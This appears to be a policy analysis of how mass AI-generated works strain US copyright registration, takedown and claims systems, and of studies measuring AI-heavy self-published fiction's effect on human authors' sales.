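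### The argument over subscriptions

Some copyright owners would like to pay for registration by subscription instead of by the claim. An applicant would pay a fixed fee each month or year and could file up to a set number of applications. Groups of visual artists asked for this after the Copyright Office invited ideas in 2018, so that people who make many pictures could register them in bulk. The Office can't offer subscriptions with its current computer system, but it is building a new one, and in March 2026 it opened an inquiry into subscriptions and other ways of charging.

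The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, and the News/Media Alliance favour subscriptions. The American Intellectual Property Law Association, whose members are lawyers, opposes them. The Copyright Office hasn't decided, but its inquiry reads very much like a case against them.

It argues on economic grounds that flat fees suit services where one more use costs almost nothing, such as streaming a film. An examiner has to read each new claim, so the hundredth application from a subscriber costs the Office about as much as the first. A subscription also would not save applicants much effort, because they would still have to complete a form and upload a copy every time.

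Suppose a subscription cost $1,000 a year and covered up to 100 applications. An illustrator who filed five would pay $200 for each, more than twice the new standard fee, so she wouldn't choose to subscribe. A mass producer who filed 100 songs would gain, because he would pay $10 for each, while the Copyright Office's full cost would be $14,354. If everybody had to subscribe, the illustrator's money would help pay for his claims. If subscriptions were optional, she could keep paying by the claim, but somebody would still have to cover the remaining $13,354, possibly through higher fees for her or more money from taxpayers.

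A subscription may also encourage people to file weaker claims. Once subscribers have paid, another claim costs them nothing, so they may as well send in works they would never have paid $85 to register. The Office warns of "speculative, low-quality, or borderline claims" that could lengthen the wait and fill the public record with poor entries. The warning doesn't single out AI and would apply to any prolific filer. But generated works make the problem more serious, because a subscriber who can produce another song for almost nothing and register it at no extra charge has no reason to stop before the limit.

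The subscription's limit on applications therefore matters most. The Office says a subscription would need a high price and a low cap, which might make it useless to the people who want it. That seems too pessimistic for news publishers and photographers, who could accept a higher price in return for a generous cap. But the Office is right about cheap, unlimited filing, which would remove the main deterrent to speculative claims. The Office also plans to let other software send applications directly into its new system. That would save publishers hours of typing, but it would also remove the tedium that now slows down anyone filing 10,000 applications.

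### Registries that check less, and a website that tightened its rules

A copyright office can handle more claims if it examines each one less closely. China's registrars mostly check that the paperwork is in order, and registration there is voluntary, as it is in the United States. The National Copyright Administration counted more than ten million registrations in 2024, over twenty times the usual American figure. The annual total had already passed six million in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI can't explain most of the 2024 total.

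A registry that doesn't examine claims is hard to overload, but its certificates are weaker evidence. If nobody has compared the claim with the work, a court can learn little more from a certificate than who made the claim and when. The American presumption that a registered copyright is valid is easier to defend when an examiner has checked the claim. In 2022 the U.S. Copyright Office studied a compromise in which owners would file a partial application at a much lower fee and leave the examination for later. Under such a system, a mass producer could file thousands of titles cheaply, and examiners would look only at the few that came to matter. The public record would fill up with claims that no one had checked.

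International figures don't yet settle whether AI is leading people to file more. According to Brachmann (2026), in *Other Barks & Bites for Friday, November 20*, the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, said in its 2026 indicators report that AI may be influencing filings. That tentative statement is weak evidence. The agency's indicators also mostly cover patents, trade marks and designs, where owners usually have to file to get a right, so a rise in those filings wouldn't show that people are registering more songs.

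The clearest example of volume straining an institution comes from outside copyright. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, is free for authors and was receiving more than 20,000 submissions a month by 2024. AI had made papers without new research, such as review articles and position papers, especially quick to write. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking these two kinds of papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them.

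That rule leaves part of the checking to somebody else, which the Copyright Office can't easily do. Another possible defence is a cap on each person, which works well against a few people who each send in hundreds of items but does almost nothing when many people each send in one more than they used to. Suppose a website that normally gets 20,000 papers a month gets 5,000 more. If 50 people sent 100 each, a cap of two papers per person would cut the extra 5,000 to 100. If 5,000 people sent one each, the cap would remove none of them.

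The Copyright Office could face many filings from a few producers or single filings from many hobbyists. A few producers with 10,000 songs apiece would be easy to spot, and fees that rose with volume would slow them down. Half a million hobbyists who each registered one AI-assisted song would roughly double the Office's work, and no cap or volume charge would affect them. But unlike arXiv's authors, they would each have to pay a fee, and at $85 most probably wouldn't register.

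## What could mass generation do to copyright enforcement?

A mass producer can accuse other people of copying his work without registering the copyright, because neither takedown notices nor YouTube's matching system requires registration. If he makes thousands of weak or false claims, novelists and musicians have to spend time answering them. They also have to look for copies of their own work among many more titles.

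More complaints are unlikely to overwhelm the automated channels, which already process billions a year with little human checking. A small federal tribunal would be much easier to overload. But a false claim can hurt its recipient even when the institution can handle the volume.

### Four ways to make a claim

The fees below come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026), a study of that tribunal, the Copyright Claims Board.

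| Channel | Fee to claim | Fee to answer | Who checks ownership first | Limit on repeat claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown notice | None | None | Often nobody | No number fixed by law |
| YouTube's Content ID | None to YouTube | None | The claimant, whom YouTube has approved | Claimants can lose access |
| Copyright Claims Board | $40, plus $60 if the case goes ahead | None | The Board's staff | 30 cases in 12 months |
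| Federal court | $405 | None, but most people need a lawyer | A judge or jury | No fixed number |

### Takedown notices

Under section 512 of the copyright statute, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website can avoid liability for what its users post if it follows certain steps, including promptly removing material when a copyright owner complains.

Suppose someone falsely tells the website hosting the novelist's book that she copied it from him. He must state, under penalty of perjury, that he has authority to act for the copyright owner, but he doesn't have to attach proof. The website removes the book. If the novelist sends a counter-notice, the website puts the book back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the accuser takes legal action against her. If she was selling 20 copies a day and earning $4 on each, three weeks off sale would cost her $1,680. Her counter-notice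 must include her name and address, which the website passes to the accuser, so a writer who uses a pen name has to reveal her identity to him.

Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a takedown notice is liable for the harm it causes, but the victim has to bring a claim to recover damages. By the end of 2025, claimants had filed 301 complaints about false notices or counter-notices with the Copyright Claims Board.

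Google received more than five billion requests to remove pages from its search results in 2025, compared with 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. One company, Link-Busters, sent over 60% of them, mostly on behalf of book publishers and against pirate libraries. Google removed about 54% of the reported pages and took no action on 3%. Most of the rest were duplicates or pages Google had not yet indexed.

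A mass producer who sent a million notices would add only 0.02% to that total. Google can absorb such numbers because software handles most of the requests, but software that compares web addresses can't be used to determine who wrote a book. Open access also attracts dishonest claimants. YouTube judged that ownership claims were probably false for more than 6% of the videos reported through its public web form in the second half of 2023. The rate of attempted abuse was ten times higher through that form than through the tools YouTube restricts to selected users.

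### Automated matching on YouTube

Content ID is the most restricted of those tools. A rights holder uploads a reference file, such as a recording, and YouTube's software searches other people's videos for the same material. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track its audience or, as most do, take its advertising income.

YouTube's Content ID system handled 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). Only 4,564 rights holders used it in 2024 (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*). Smaller creators can get access to it through approved companies, including music distributors, which manage claims for thousands of clients. YouTube therefore relies on the distributor to know whether a client owns a song.

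An uploader can dispute a claim for free, but the claimant, not YouTube, reviews the dispute and can release the claim or uphold it. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of claims and won over 65% of those disputes, because the claimant either released the claim or failed to answer in time. People presumably dispute the claims they think are wrong, so undisputed claims are probably more accurate. But some uploaders may accept a false claim because they don't understand it or because the video earns too little to be worth arguing about.

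Even a very low error rate produces many invalid claims at this scale. Vydia, a music distributor, says that 0.02% of its more than six million claims, or about 1,200, turned out to be invalid. The same rate across all of YouTube would mean 500,000 invalid claims in 2025.

### Two cases

Few documented cases exist of people using generated works to make copyright claims, and in the best-known one, the claims may not have involved AI. In January 2026, Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, found that somebody had put AI-generated covers of her songs on her Spotify profile. In March, a user calling himself Murphy Rider uploaded videos through Vydia, never made them public, and used them to claim income from Campbell's own YouTube performances. The songs were in the public domain, but Campbell owned the rights in her recordings. Vydia later released the claims and banned the user.

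Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, says in Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) that the two incidents were separate. He argues that a match requires the same recording, so an AI imitation wouldn't have produced one. He thinks the user noticed that Campbell's recordings weren't in the matching databases and added them before she did. LaManna has an interest in defending his company, but his explanation is plausible, and if he is right, the fraud needed no AI.

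Techdirt's *YouTuber Copyright Struck After Others Layer AI Voiceovers On Video Game Music* describes a case in which AI played a clearer part. Several people took Akira Yamaoka's music for the video game *Silent Hill 2*, added AI-generated voices, and set up automatic enforcement for the result. The YouTuber Nubzombie, who had posted a video of himself playing the game, then received a complaint over the music. The claimants' track resembled his video because both contained Yamaoka's music, and the generated voice only made the track look like a new work.

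The claimants in both cases relied on somebody else's recording, so neither case shows that a catalogue of original generated songs produces false matches. They do show that a distributor may accept a reference file from someone who doesn't own its contents, and AI makes it easy to produce thousands of such files with small differences. How often this happens is unknown, since a musician who loses a few dollars to a false claim is unlikely to make the news.

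### The Copyright Claims Board

The Claims Board, which opened in 2022, decides disputes over up to $30,000 and is meant for people without lawyers. A claimant must have applied to register the work. The Board's staff check that the claim makes legal sense before the claimant can formally deliver it to the person accused. That person then has 60 days to opt out. Opting out is free and ends the case, though the claimant can still go to federal court. If the accused person neither opts out nor responds, the Board can decide the case without them.

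The Copyright Claims Board has only eight staff: three officers who decide cases, three attorneys and two other employees. It received 462 claims in the year to June 2025 and another 340 in the following six and a half months. In May 2026, Perlmutter told a Senate subcommittee that the total since the board opened had passed 2,000 (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026). That implies at least 2.4 claims a day since the start of 2026, up from 1.7 in late 2025, though nobody has shown that AI caused the rise.

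The Board spends as much as three quarters of its time on initial checks, and only 43% of claims have passed them. The U.S. Copyright Office warns that an influx of claims written with AI could add to this work. Those claims could come from human artists as easily as from mass producers.

A claimant can start no more than 30 cases in any 12 months, so one mass producer can't swamp the Board. But twenty people filing 30 claims each would add 600, about as many as the Board expected for the whole of its fourth year. Their filing fees would come to $24,000:

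20 claimants × 30 claims × $40 = $24,000.

Bulk claimants would also need to apply for registration, because the Board checks claims and would reject any without an application. If the caseload became unmanageable, the Board could temporarily stop accepting new claims, but that would shut out the novelist as well as the bulk claimants.

Abuse has been rare so far, and no lawyer or law firm has come close to the higher limit that applies to them. The Board can make a claimant who acts in bad faith pay the other side's costs, and it bars anyone who acts in bad faith twice within a year from filing for the next 12 months.

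However, filing a claim with the Board counts as legal action under section 512, so it can stop a website from restoring material after a counter-notice. The Office is already worried about a rise in claims that plainly fail the Board's requirements and appear to be filed only to keep material offline. The novelist's accuser could file a claim for $40 and keep her book off sale well beyond the original three weeks.

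The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants a claim to block a counter-notice only if it passes the initial check. The Copyright Office hesitates because the check can take weeks or months, during which a pirated copy would go back online. Checking these claims faster would reduce both problems, but the Copyright Claims Board doesn't have the staff to do it.

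### Suing in federal court

Claimants file several thousand copyright suits a year in federal court. A claimant must get a decision on registration before suing, pay a filing fee, and risk having to pay the other side's lawyers. A judge can also punish a claimant for bringing a baseless case. These requirements and risks make federal court a poor place for a mass producer to try hundreds of weak claims.

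They also keep out honest creators. According to figures from 2021, the median copyright case took 543 days to reach summary judgment (a decision without a trial) and 832 days to reach trial. Contested cases at the Board have taken 615 days on average, so a claim there isn't always quicker, but the parties can manage without lawyers.

### Searching a larger market

There are no good measurements of how much longer creators now spend looking for copies of their work. The increase depends on how they search. If 3,000 new romances appear each month and a novelist spends two minutes looking at each, she needs 100 hours a month. If the number of new romances doubles, she needs 200 hours, which leaves her little time to write.

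A novelist looking for pirated copies of her book can search for a few distinctive sentences from it, which takes about the same time however many titles are on sale. This will find copies of her text, but not a book in which AI has reworded every line while keeping her scenes, characters and plot twists in order. Such a book could still infringe her copyright, and it would be much harder to find. Human plagiarists could always disguise their copying this way, but rewriting a novel took them weeks.

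Software that looks for similar stories would help, but it would raise more false alarms as the market grew. If it wrongly flagged one book in 500, she would have six books a month to read and rule out with the 3,000 romances, and twelve with 6,000. Even after a successful complaint, a pirate can list the book again under another pen name.

Large companies can pay others to search. Sony Music says it has targeted more than 135,000 AI imitations of its artists for removal from streaming services. YouTube offers a free tool that finds copies of a creator's videos, and over three million channels had access to it by the end of 2023. But the tool searches only YouTube, and the AI covers of Campbell's songs were on Spotify.

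### When two songs match by accident

A mass producer doesn't have to copy anyone to end up with a song that resembles somebody else's. In 2020 Damien Riehl, a lawyer, and Noah Rubin, a programmer, publicised a project called All the Music that shows why. Their program wrote out every possible melody of 12 notes using 8 pitches. There are 8 choices for each of the 12 notes, so the number of melodies is

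8¹² = 68,719,476,736.

Riehl and Rubin saved the melodies on a hard drive and gave up any rights they might have in them. They wanted to help songwriters accused of copying, by showing that the number of short melodies is limited and that people will sometimes arrive at the same one independently.

The same figure shows what happens when a catalogue grows. Streaming services carry more than 100 million tracks. Suppose that each has one memorable phrase of this kind, that every sequence is equally likely, and that a mass producer releases 10,000 songs:

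expected matches = 10,000 × 100,000,000 ÷ 68.7 billion ≈ 15.

The chance that any of his songs matches one by a particular songwriter with 50 songs is less than one in 100,000. But if he is willing to accuse any songwriter, he can expect about 15 matches in the whole market. If he counts a match of only eight notes, the number of possible phrases falls to about 16.8 million and the expected matches rise to roughly 60,000. Real melodies tend to use small steps and repeated notes, so matches would be more common than this. Including rhythm would make them rarer, because there would be 531,441 times as many melodies if each of the 12 notes could have one of three lengths.

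Generating the melodies in All the Music does not prove that Riehl and Rubin ever owned them. No person chose the notes of any individual melody, and listing every possibility involves no creative selection, much as Rural's alphabetical directory involved none. Giving the melodies to the public doesn't release existing songs from copyright, because nobody can give away another person's rights. It also doesn't stop a songwriter from owning a new song whose melody is on the drive, because copyright requires originality, not novelty.

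### What it costs to prove you didn't copy

A songwriter who wrote her melody independently hasn't infringed, even if a mass producer's catalogue contains the same melody. In court, the producer would have to prove that she copied his song, usually by showing that the two songs are similar and that she had a reasonable opportunity to hear his. Judges generally want more than proof that his song was online. A track with 12 plays is therefore weak evidence that she had that opportunity, and most tracks in a very large catalogue are likely to be obscure.

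She would still need dated drafts, recordings of early versions or witnesses to support her account, and perhaps a musicologist to explain why the phrase is common. If her lawyer spent 50 hours on the case at $400 an hour, the bill would be $20,000. In 2014 the rapper Marcus Gray sued Katy Perry over an eight-note pattern in her song "Dark Horse". A jury awarded Gray and his co-writers $2.8 million in 2019. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and in 2022, eight years after the suit began, an appeals court agreed that the pattern was too commonplace to protect.

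The Claims Board is cheaper for a defendant because she can answer without a lawyer, and no case there has yet involved an expert witness. But a claimant may never need to file. He could have software write 1,000 letters that each demand $500 and threaten a claim, and he would collect $15,000 if 3% of the recipients paid. The Board's limit of 30 cases applies only to filings, not to letters. Copyright owners told the Office that the Board's existence makes infringers more willing to settle, but its existence could equally frighten people who have done nothing wrong.

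### What Cox v. Sony changed

When someone really has copied the novelist's book, a takedown notice is usually the cheapest response. It works partly because website operators fear being liable for their users' infringement, and the Supreme Court reduced that risk on 25 March 2026.

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, music companies sued an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were downloading pirated songs. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed, ruling that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, and that knowing some customers infringe isn't enough.

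The steps in section 512 are voluntary, but they protect companies that might otherwise be liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that, under the majority's rule, internet providers now have little reason to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) adds that copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold online shops and AI companies responsible as well. *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Perlmutter told senators the decision left "a bit of a hole in the law". *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (Bercu, 2026) replies that the Court did not tell providers to ignore infringement, which is true but does not address Sotomayor's concern that the ruling weakens their incentives to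 act on it.

An online bookshop faces more legal risk than Cox did. The decision did not change a separate rule under which a company can be liable if it profits directly from an infringement that it has the power to stop. Cox was not liable under that rule because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did. A bookshop that takes a commission on every pirated novel and can delist it is in a much weaker position. Bookshops therefore have good reason to keep acting on notices, and nobody has yet shown that they have stopped.

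If some websites do stop, creators with little money will suffer most. A record company can afford to sue individual infringers. A novelist might not know the name of the person selling her book. The Copyright Claims Board can't hear her claim if the seller lives abroad, and it can't order him to stop unless he agrees. But a website operator who worries less about liability can take time to examine a doubtful notice before removing anything, which would help the novelist if someone falsely accused her of infringement.

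Congress could broaden the rule on liability or require some of the section 512 steps. Members of both chambers have introduced bills that would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. Perlmutter supports that approach, with safeguards. Blocking foreign sites would do little about a reworded copy of the novelist's book on an ordinary shopping site, where most of her readers are.

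### Making the claimant prove authorship

In the United States, the human authorship requirement also protects a songwriter sued by a mass producer. To show that AI wrote the melody, she can ask for his prompts, drafts and project files. If he disclaimed the melody when he registered the song, the public record already supports her. By May 2026 the Copyright Office had registered more than 7,000 claims with disclaimers of AI-generated material.

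This defence becomes stronger as a catalogue grows. A songwriter can usually explain how she wrote one melody, but a man suing over one of his 10,000 songs would have to show what a person contributed to that song, and he may have no record of it. Generating another song takes him seconds, while producing honest evidence that a person wrote it takes much longer.

Nobody asks a claimant for that evidence when he sends a takedown notice or uploads a reference file, and a songwriter who pays $500 to settle a threatened claim never gets the chance to ask for it.

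## Have AI-generated books reduced what human authors earn?

Mass producers can draw readers away from a novelist without copying her book. This is usually called market dilution, which means a fall in the sales or income of existing works because many substitutes enter the market. It has probably happened in self-published genre fiction. In seven of the eight genres examined, books without AI text earned less at launch in 2025 than in 2023. It is uncertain how much of that fall AI caused, and the most striking figures, which imply that revenue per book fell by more than half, exaggerate the loss.

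### How much do books with AI text sell?

Chakrabarty and colleagues drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction, about 60% of it romance, that came out on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out titles with practically no sales. A large publisher gave them daily sales figures up to June 2026. They then split the full text of all 14,419 books into passages and ran each through Pangram, a program that judges whether AI wrote a text. A book's score is the share of its passages that Pangram flagged:

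AI score = 100 × flagged passages ÷ all passages.

| AI score | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% ("AI-heavy") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The table covers sales from any pre-orders and each book's first 90 days on sale. The average AI-heavy book earned about half as much as the average book with no AI text. Because the threshold is only 25%, some AI-heavy books are still mostly human writing. Books with a score above 50%, which are closer to generated works in the strict sense, made up 15% of titles and earned 7.1% of revenue.

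Those averages cover more than three years, and the AI-heavy share of all copies sold grew throughout, from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Some of these books sold very well. Every quarter, the researchers listed the 25 best-ranked books from their sample in each genre, and by the end AI-heavy books made up 31% of the newcomers to those lists.

AI-heavy books made up 20% of sales, so they can have taken at most roughly a fifth of the other books' sales. For every 100 copies sold, 20 were AI-heavy, and if all 20 buyers would otherwise have chosen another book in the sample, the other books would have sold 100 copies instead of 80. The loss was smaller if some people bought AI-heavy books on top of their usual reading, or in place of older novels. This limit doesn't account for any price cuts that authors made to compete, or for books with a little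 AI text, which made up another 19% of sales.

### Why the headline figures exaggerate

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of sampled titles that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold. Quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling title at the end, as a fraction of what it was at the start, was therefore

8.9 ÷ 19.2 ≈ 0.46,

which is a fall of about 54%.

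But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so in the first quarter every book in it was new. Three years later most of them were old, and novels tend to sell best when they are new. Suppose that 100 books come out every quarter, and that each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. Revenue per title starts at $1,000. By the thirteenth quarter there are 100 new books and 1,200 old ones, and revenue per title is

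(100 × $1,000 + 1,200 × $200) ÷ 1,300 ≈ $262.

That is a fall of 74%, although nothing about the market has changed and every author earns exactly what authors earned before.

The growth figures need the same correction. The total number of books released in the sample grew 38.3-fold, but it would have grown 13-fold over the 13 quarters even at a steady pace. The average quarterly pace was thus about three times that of the first quarter (38.3 ÷ 13 ≈ 2.9). Readers also did not start spending nine times as much on novels. In the invented example, revenue rises 3.4-fold only because the sample leaves out everything published before it began, so growth in total revenue can't show that AI books enlarged the market.

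### Comparing books of the same age

Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a better comparison, in which they counted only what each book earned during its launch, so books from 2025 had as long to sell as books from 2023. Among books that sold at least one copy, launch revenue per book fell in six of the eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases.

Average revenue per book can fall without any author earning less. If 100 novels earn $1,000 each and 100 AI-heavy books that earn $200 each join them, the average falls to $600, but the novels still earn $1,000 each. So the researchers repeated the comparison using only books with no AI text. Revenue per book fell in seven of the eight genres and rose by 35% in the other, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. This is the best evidence in the study that people who write without AI now earn less from each book.

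It doesn't prove that AI is the reason. Human authors may also have released more competing books, Amazon may have changed how it recommends titles, or readers may have spent their money on something else. The researchers answer that AI text reached the fantasy and horror group latest and least, and that a general slump should have hurt those books too. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on one group of genres that may have become more popular for unrelated reasons. The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. AI text was already spreading in 2024, but revenue per book rose that year for books with and without it, and fell only in 2025.

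The researchers also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in genres where AI-heavy books were rarest, and about 63% in genres where AI-heavy books were most common. Part of this difference is expected, because AI-heavy books will hold more of the top places in a genre if they make up more of it, even if every book has the same chance of success.

Individual authors have described sharper losses. Holloway's *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books* cites Jess Michaels, a self-published novelist who says her sales have dropped steeply as ChatGPT has improved. Her experience fits the pattern, but one writer's sales can fall for many reasons.

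### Kindle Unlimited

Books with no AI text had a smaller lead over AI-heavy ones in genres with many titles in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay a monthly fee to borrow as many of the service's books as they like, and Amazon pays the authors from a shared fund. The lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in sales and 8.4 points smaller in revenue than in genres with few Kindle Unlimited titles.

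One likely explanation is that subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author. A reader who would hesitate to pay $5 for a generated romance may borrow it and give up after a chapter. But the researchers compared only some of the eight genres, dropping the ones in the middle, and they don't claim that Kindle Unlimited caused the difference.

Their sales data also don't separate borrowed copies from bought ones. They calculated revenue by multiplying copies by price, which isn't what Amazon pays for a borrowed book, and they didn't subtract Amazon's commission. A 10% fall in the revenue they calculated therefore doesn't necessarily mean a 10% fall in an author's pay. An author's yearly income also depends on how many books she releases, which an average per book leaves out.

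### What happened to the number of human-written books?

Novelists have not so far published less, as one might expect if AI were driving them out of work. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied the roughly ten million English-language ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025, including nonfiction and books from traditional publishers. They took a random sample of 331,360 titles and ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them. The third column below shows their yearly totals multiplied by the share of titles with no detected AI.

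| Year | New ebooks | New ebooks with no detected AI | Share with detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 1.29 million | near 0% |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 1.35 million | 23% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 1.22 million | 34% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 1.45 million | 53% |

Almost all of the growth consists of books with detected AI. The totals also make the 2024 rise in revenue per book slightly less puzzling, since total releases grew by only 5% that year, then by 67% in 2025, when revenue per book fell. But the match is far from perfect, because the number of AI titles had already grown by about half in 2024.

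Most of the new books attract few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for sales, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. Books with detected AI use received about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Much of this gap exists because newcomers and less successful authors adopted AI more often. When the economists compared books by the same author, only 35% to 40% of the gap remained.

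If weaker authors are the ones who switch to AI, those who remain in the group without AI text should be stronger on average, and their revenue per book should rise. That makes the fall in launch revenue harder to dismiss.

Reimers and Waldfogel also found that the average readership of books with no detected AI stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues found falling revenue. Both can be true, because the first result covers all kinds of ebooks and the second only self-published fiction. The two teams also averaged differently. If nine books sell 100 copies each and a tenth drops from 10,000 copies to 5,000, average sales fall by 46%. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged logarithms, which gives bestsellers much less weight, so their method would show a loss of only 7% per book. A fall in revenue that mainly affected successful self-published novels would barely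 show up in their figures.

Their measure is also less precise for recent books, because they estimated how many ratings each book would have after six years. For a book from late 2025, that means projecting from a few months of data.

To see whether AI displaced authors who were already publishing, the economists collected every book in eight narrow categories, such as women detectives and US travel. Authors who had started before 2023 released more books from 2024 on. The newest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, adds that these authors' output without AI stayed stable. Stable output doesn't show that their incomes held up, because a novelist could still write one book a year and earn less from it.

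Illustrators have responded differently. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that on Pixiv, a Japanese website for sharing drawings, artists who draw characters from franchises such as Pokémon cut their uploads more where AI pictures had become more common. Novelists may cut their output later, since a book takes longer to finish and an author may be committed to a series. They may also have stronger reasons to continue than people who post pictures online.

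### Can software tell who wrote a book?

All the figures on AI text above depend on Pangram. Its maker reports that version 3.3, which the 2026 study of novels used, wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts and misses 0.14% of AI texts. These rates deserve some caution because the company tested its own product, but books published before ChatGPT offer an independent check. Reimers and Waldfogel ran Pangram on previews of 9,923 titles from 2020 to 2022, and it flagged almost none.

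Small errors can add up over a whole novel, because a single flagged passage is enough to move a book out of the group with no AI text. If a novel has 200 passages and Pangram wrongly flags each with a chance of 0.04%, then

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰ ≈ 8%.

Some books with a low AI score may therefore contain no AI text. This matters little for the AI-heavy group, because a human-written book of that length would need about 50 false flags to be placed there.

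AI text that escapes detection is a bigger problem. In the 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, an earlier version of Pangram caught 97% of the text that ordinary AI models wrote from instructions, but only 3% of the text from models trained further on one author's books. Nobody knows how many sellers on Amazon use such models. If 10% of the supposedly human books from 2025 were AI books that earned half as much, they would lower the group's average by 5%, making the loss to human authors look larger than it was.

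Reimers and Waldfogel also check Pangram's estimate without using a detector. If AI books accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022, they would have made up about 58% of releases in 2025. Pangram found 53%. The figures are close enough to make a very large error in Pangram's estimate unlikely, though AI may also have encouraged some people to write more books in their own words.

### Do a few people produce most of the books?

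Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 author names for up to a year after each name's first AI-heavy book. Only 311, or 38%, released books faster than before. Most of the others never published a second AI-heavy book in the sample. Of the 385 names that published a second one, 287 sped up. That figure slightly overstates the change, because a name with no earlier books counts as having sped up as soon as it releases another.

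The most productive quarter of those 385 names, about 96 of them, released 60.5% of the group's later AI-heavy books. Output is concentrated, but dozens of sellers, rather than a few, produce most of these books.

Pen names probably make the concentration look lower than it is. Coral Hart produced more than 200 romances in 2025 under 21 pen names, according to Futurism. The researchers' method would treat her as 21 authors who each publish about ten books a year, the same number she used to write on her own. She now says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, and she advises other authors not to disclose that they use it (Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026)).

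According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), Hart thinks Amazon's recommendations favour authors who release a book at least once a month, and says she knows authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. Mass production of novels is therefore older than AI, but a ghostwriter takes weeks and charges a fee, while one of Hart's programs finished a novel in about 45 minutes during an interview with the New York Times.

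She produces books quickly, but they aren't popular. Aftermath, which covers games and internet culture, reports that most of her titles have one or two stars on Goodreads, where readers review books.

The most successful AI-heavy books earned far more than Hart's, and their sellers didn't need hundreds of titles. The best-selling one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies in a year, outselling all 200 or so of Hart's 2025 books combined. The top author name took in $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon's commission. Competing with that author is a different problem for a novelist from having a book lost among thousands of generated romances. Readers are choosing those particular books in large numbers, and eight titles are few enough for a person to have edited every page.

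### Do readers prefer human writing?

A 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues suggests that readers who dislike AI writing give human authors only weak protection. Graduates of leading US creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same from written instructions. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of these authors and had it repeat the task.

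Readers compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. Of these readers, 28 were trained writers and 516 were other people with a college education. The researchers reported odds ratios, which compare the odds that readers picked the AI passage with the odds that they picked the human one. If p is the chance of picking the AI passage, then

odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))².

When AI wrote passages from instructions alone, trained writers judging quality picked the AI passage about 27% of the time (an odds ratio of 0.13). The table shows how often each group picked the AI passage.

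| Who judged the writing | AI with instructions only | AI trained further on one author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers | 57% | 70% |

Ordinary readers slightly preferred the AI passages even before the extra training. But they hardly agreed about which passages were good, so the result reflects varied tastes more than a shared preference for AI. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

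Readers who prefer a 450-word passage won't necessarily buy the novel, though. Buyers on Amazon also look at the price, the reviews and the author's name, and they won't come back for a sequel if the plot stops making sense halfway through. That may be why AI-heavy books earn about half as much as others, even though readers in a blind test don't mind the prose. Their average star rating is also lower, at 4.22 against 4.46.

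Many of those buyers don't know that they are reading AI text. None of the 14,419 novels in the 2026 study had a disclosure about AI text. Amazon asks authors to report AI-generated text but doesn't pass the information on to customers. "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," Elizabeth Ann West, a publisher whose company labels its AI novels, told the New York Times, according to The Decoder. The researchers had no data on whether labels would reduce sales, so they couldn't say how much AI-heavy books gain from readers not knowing.

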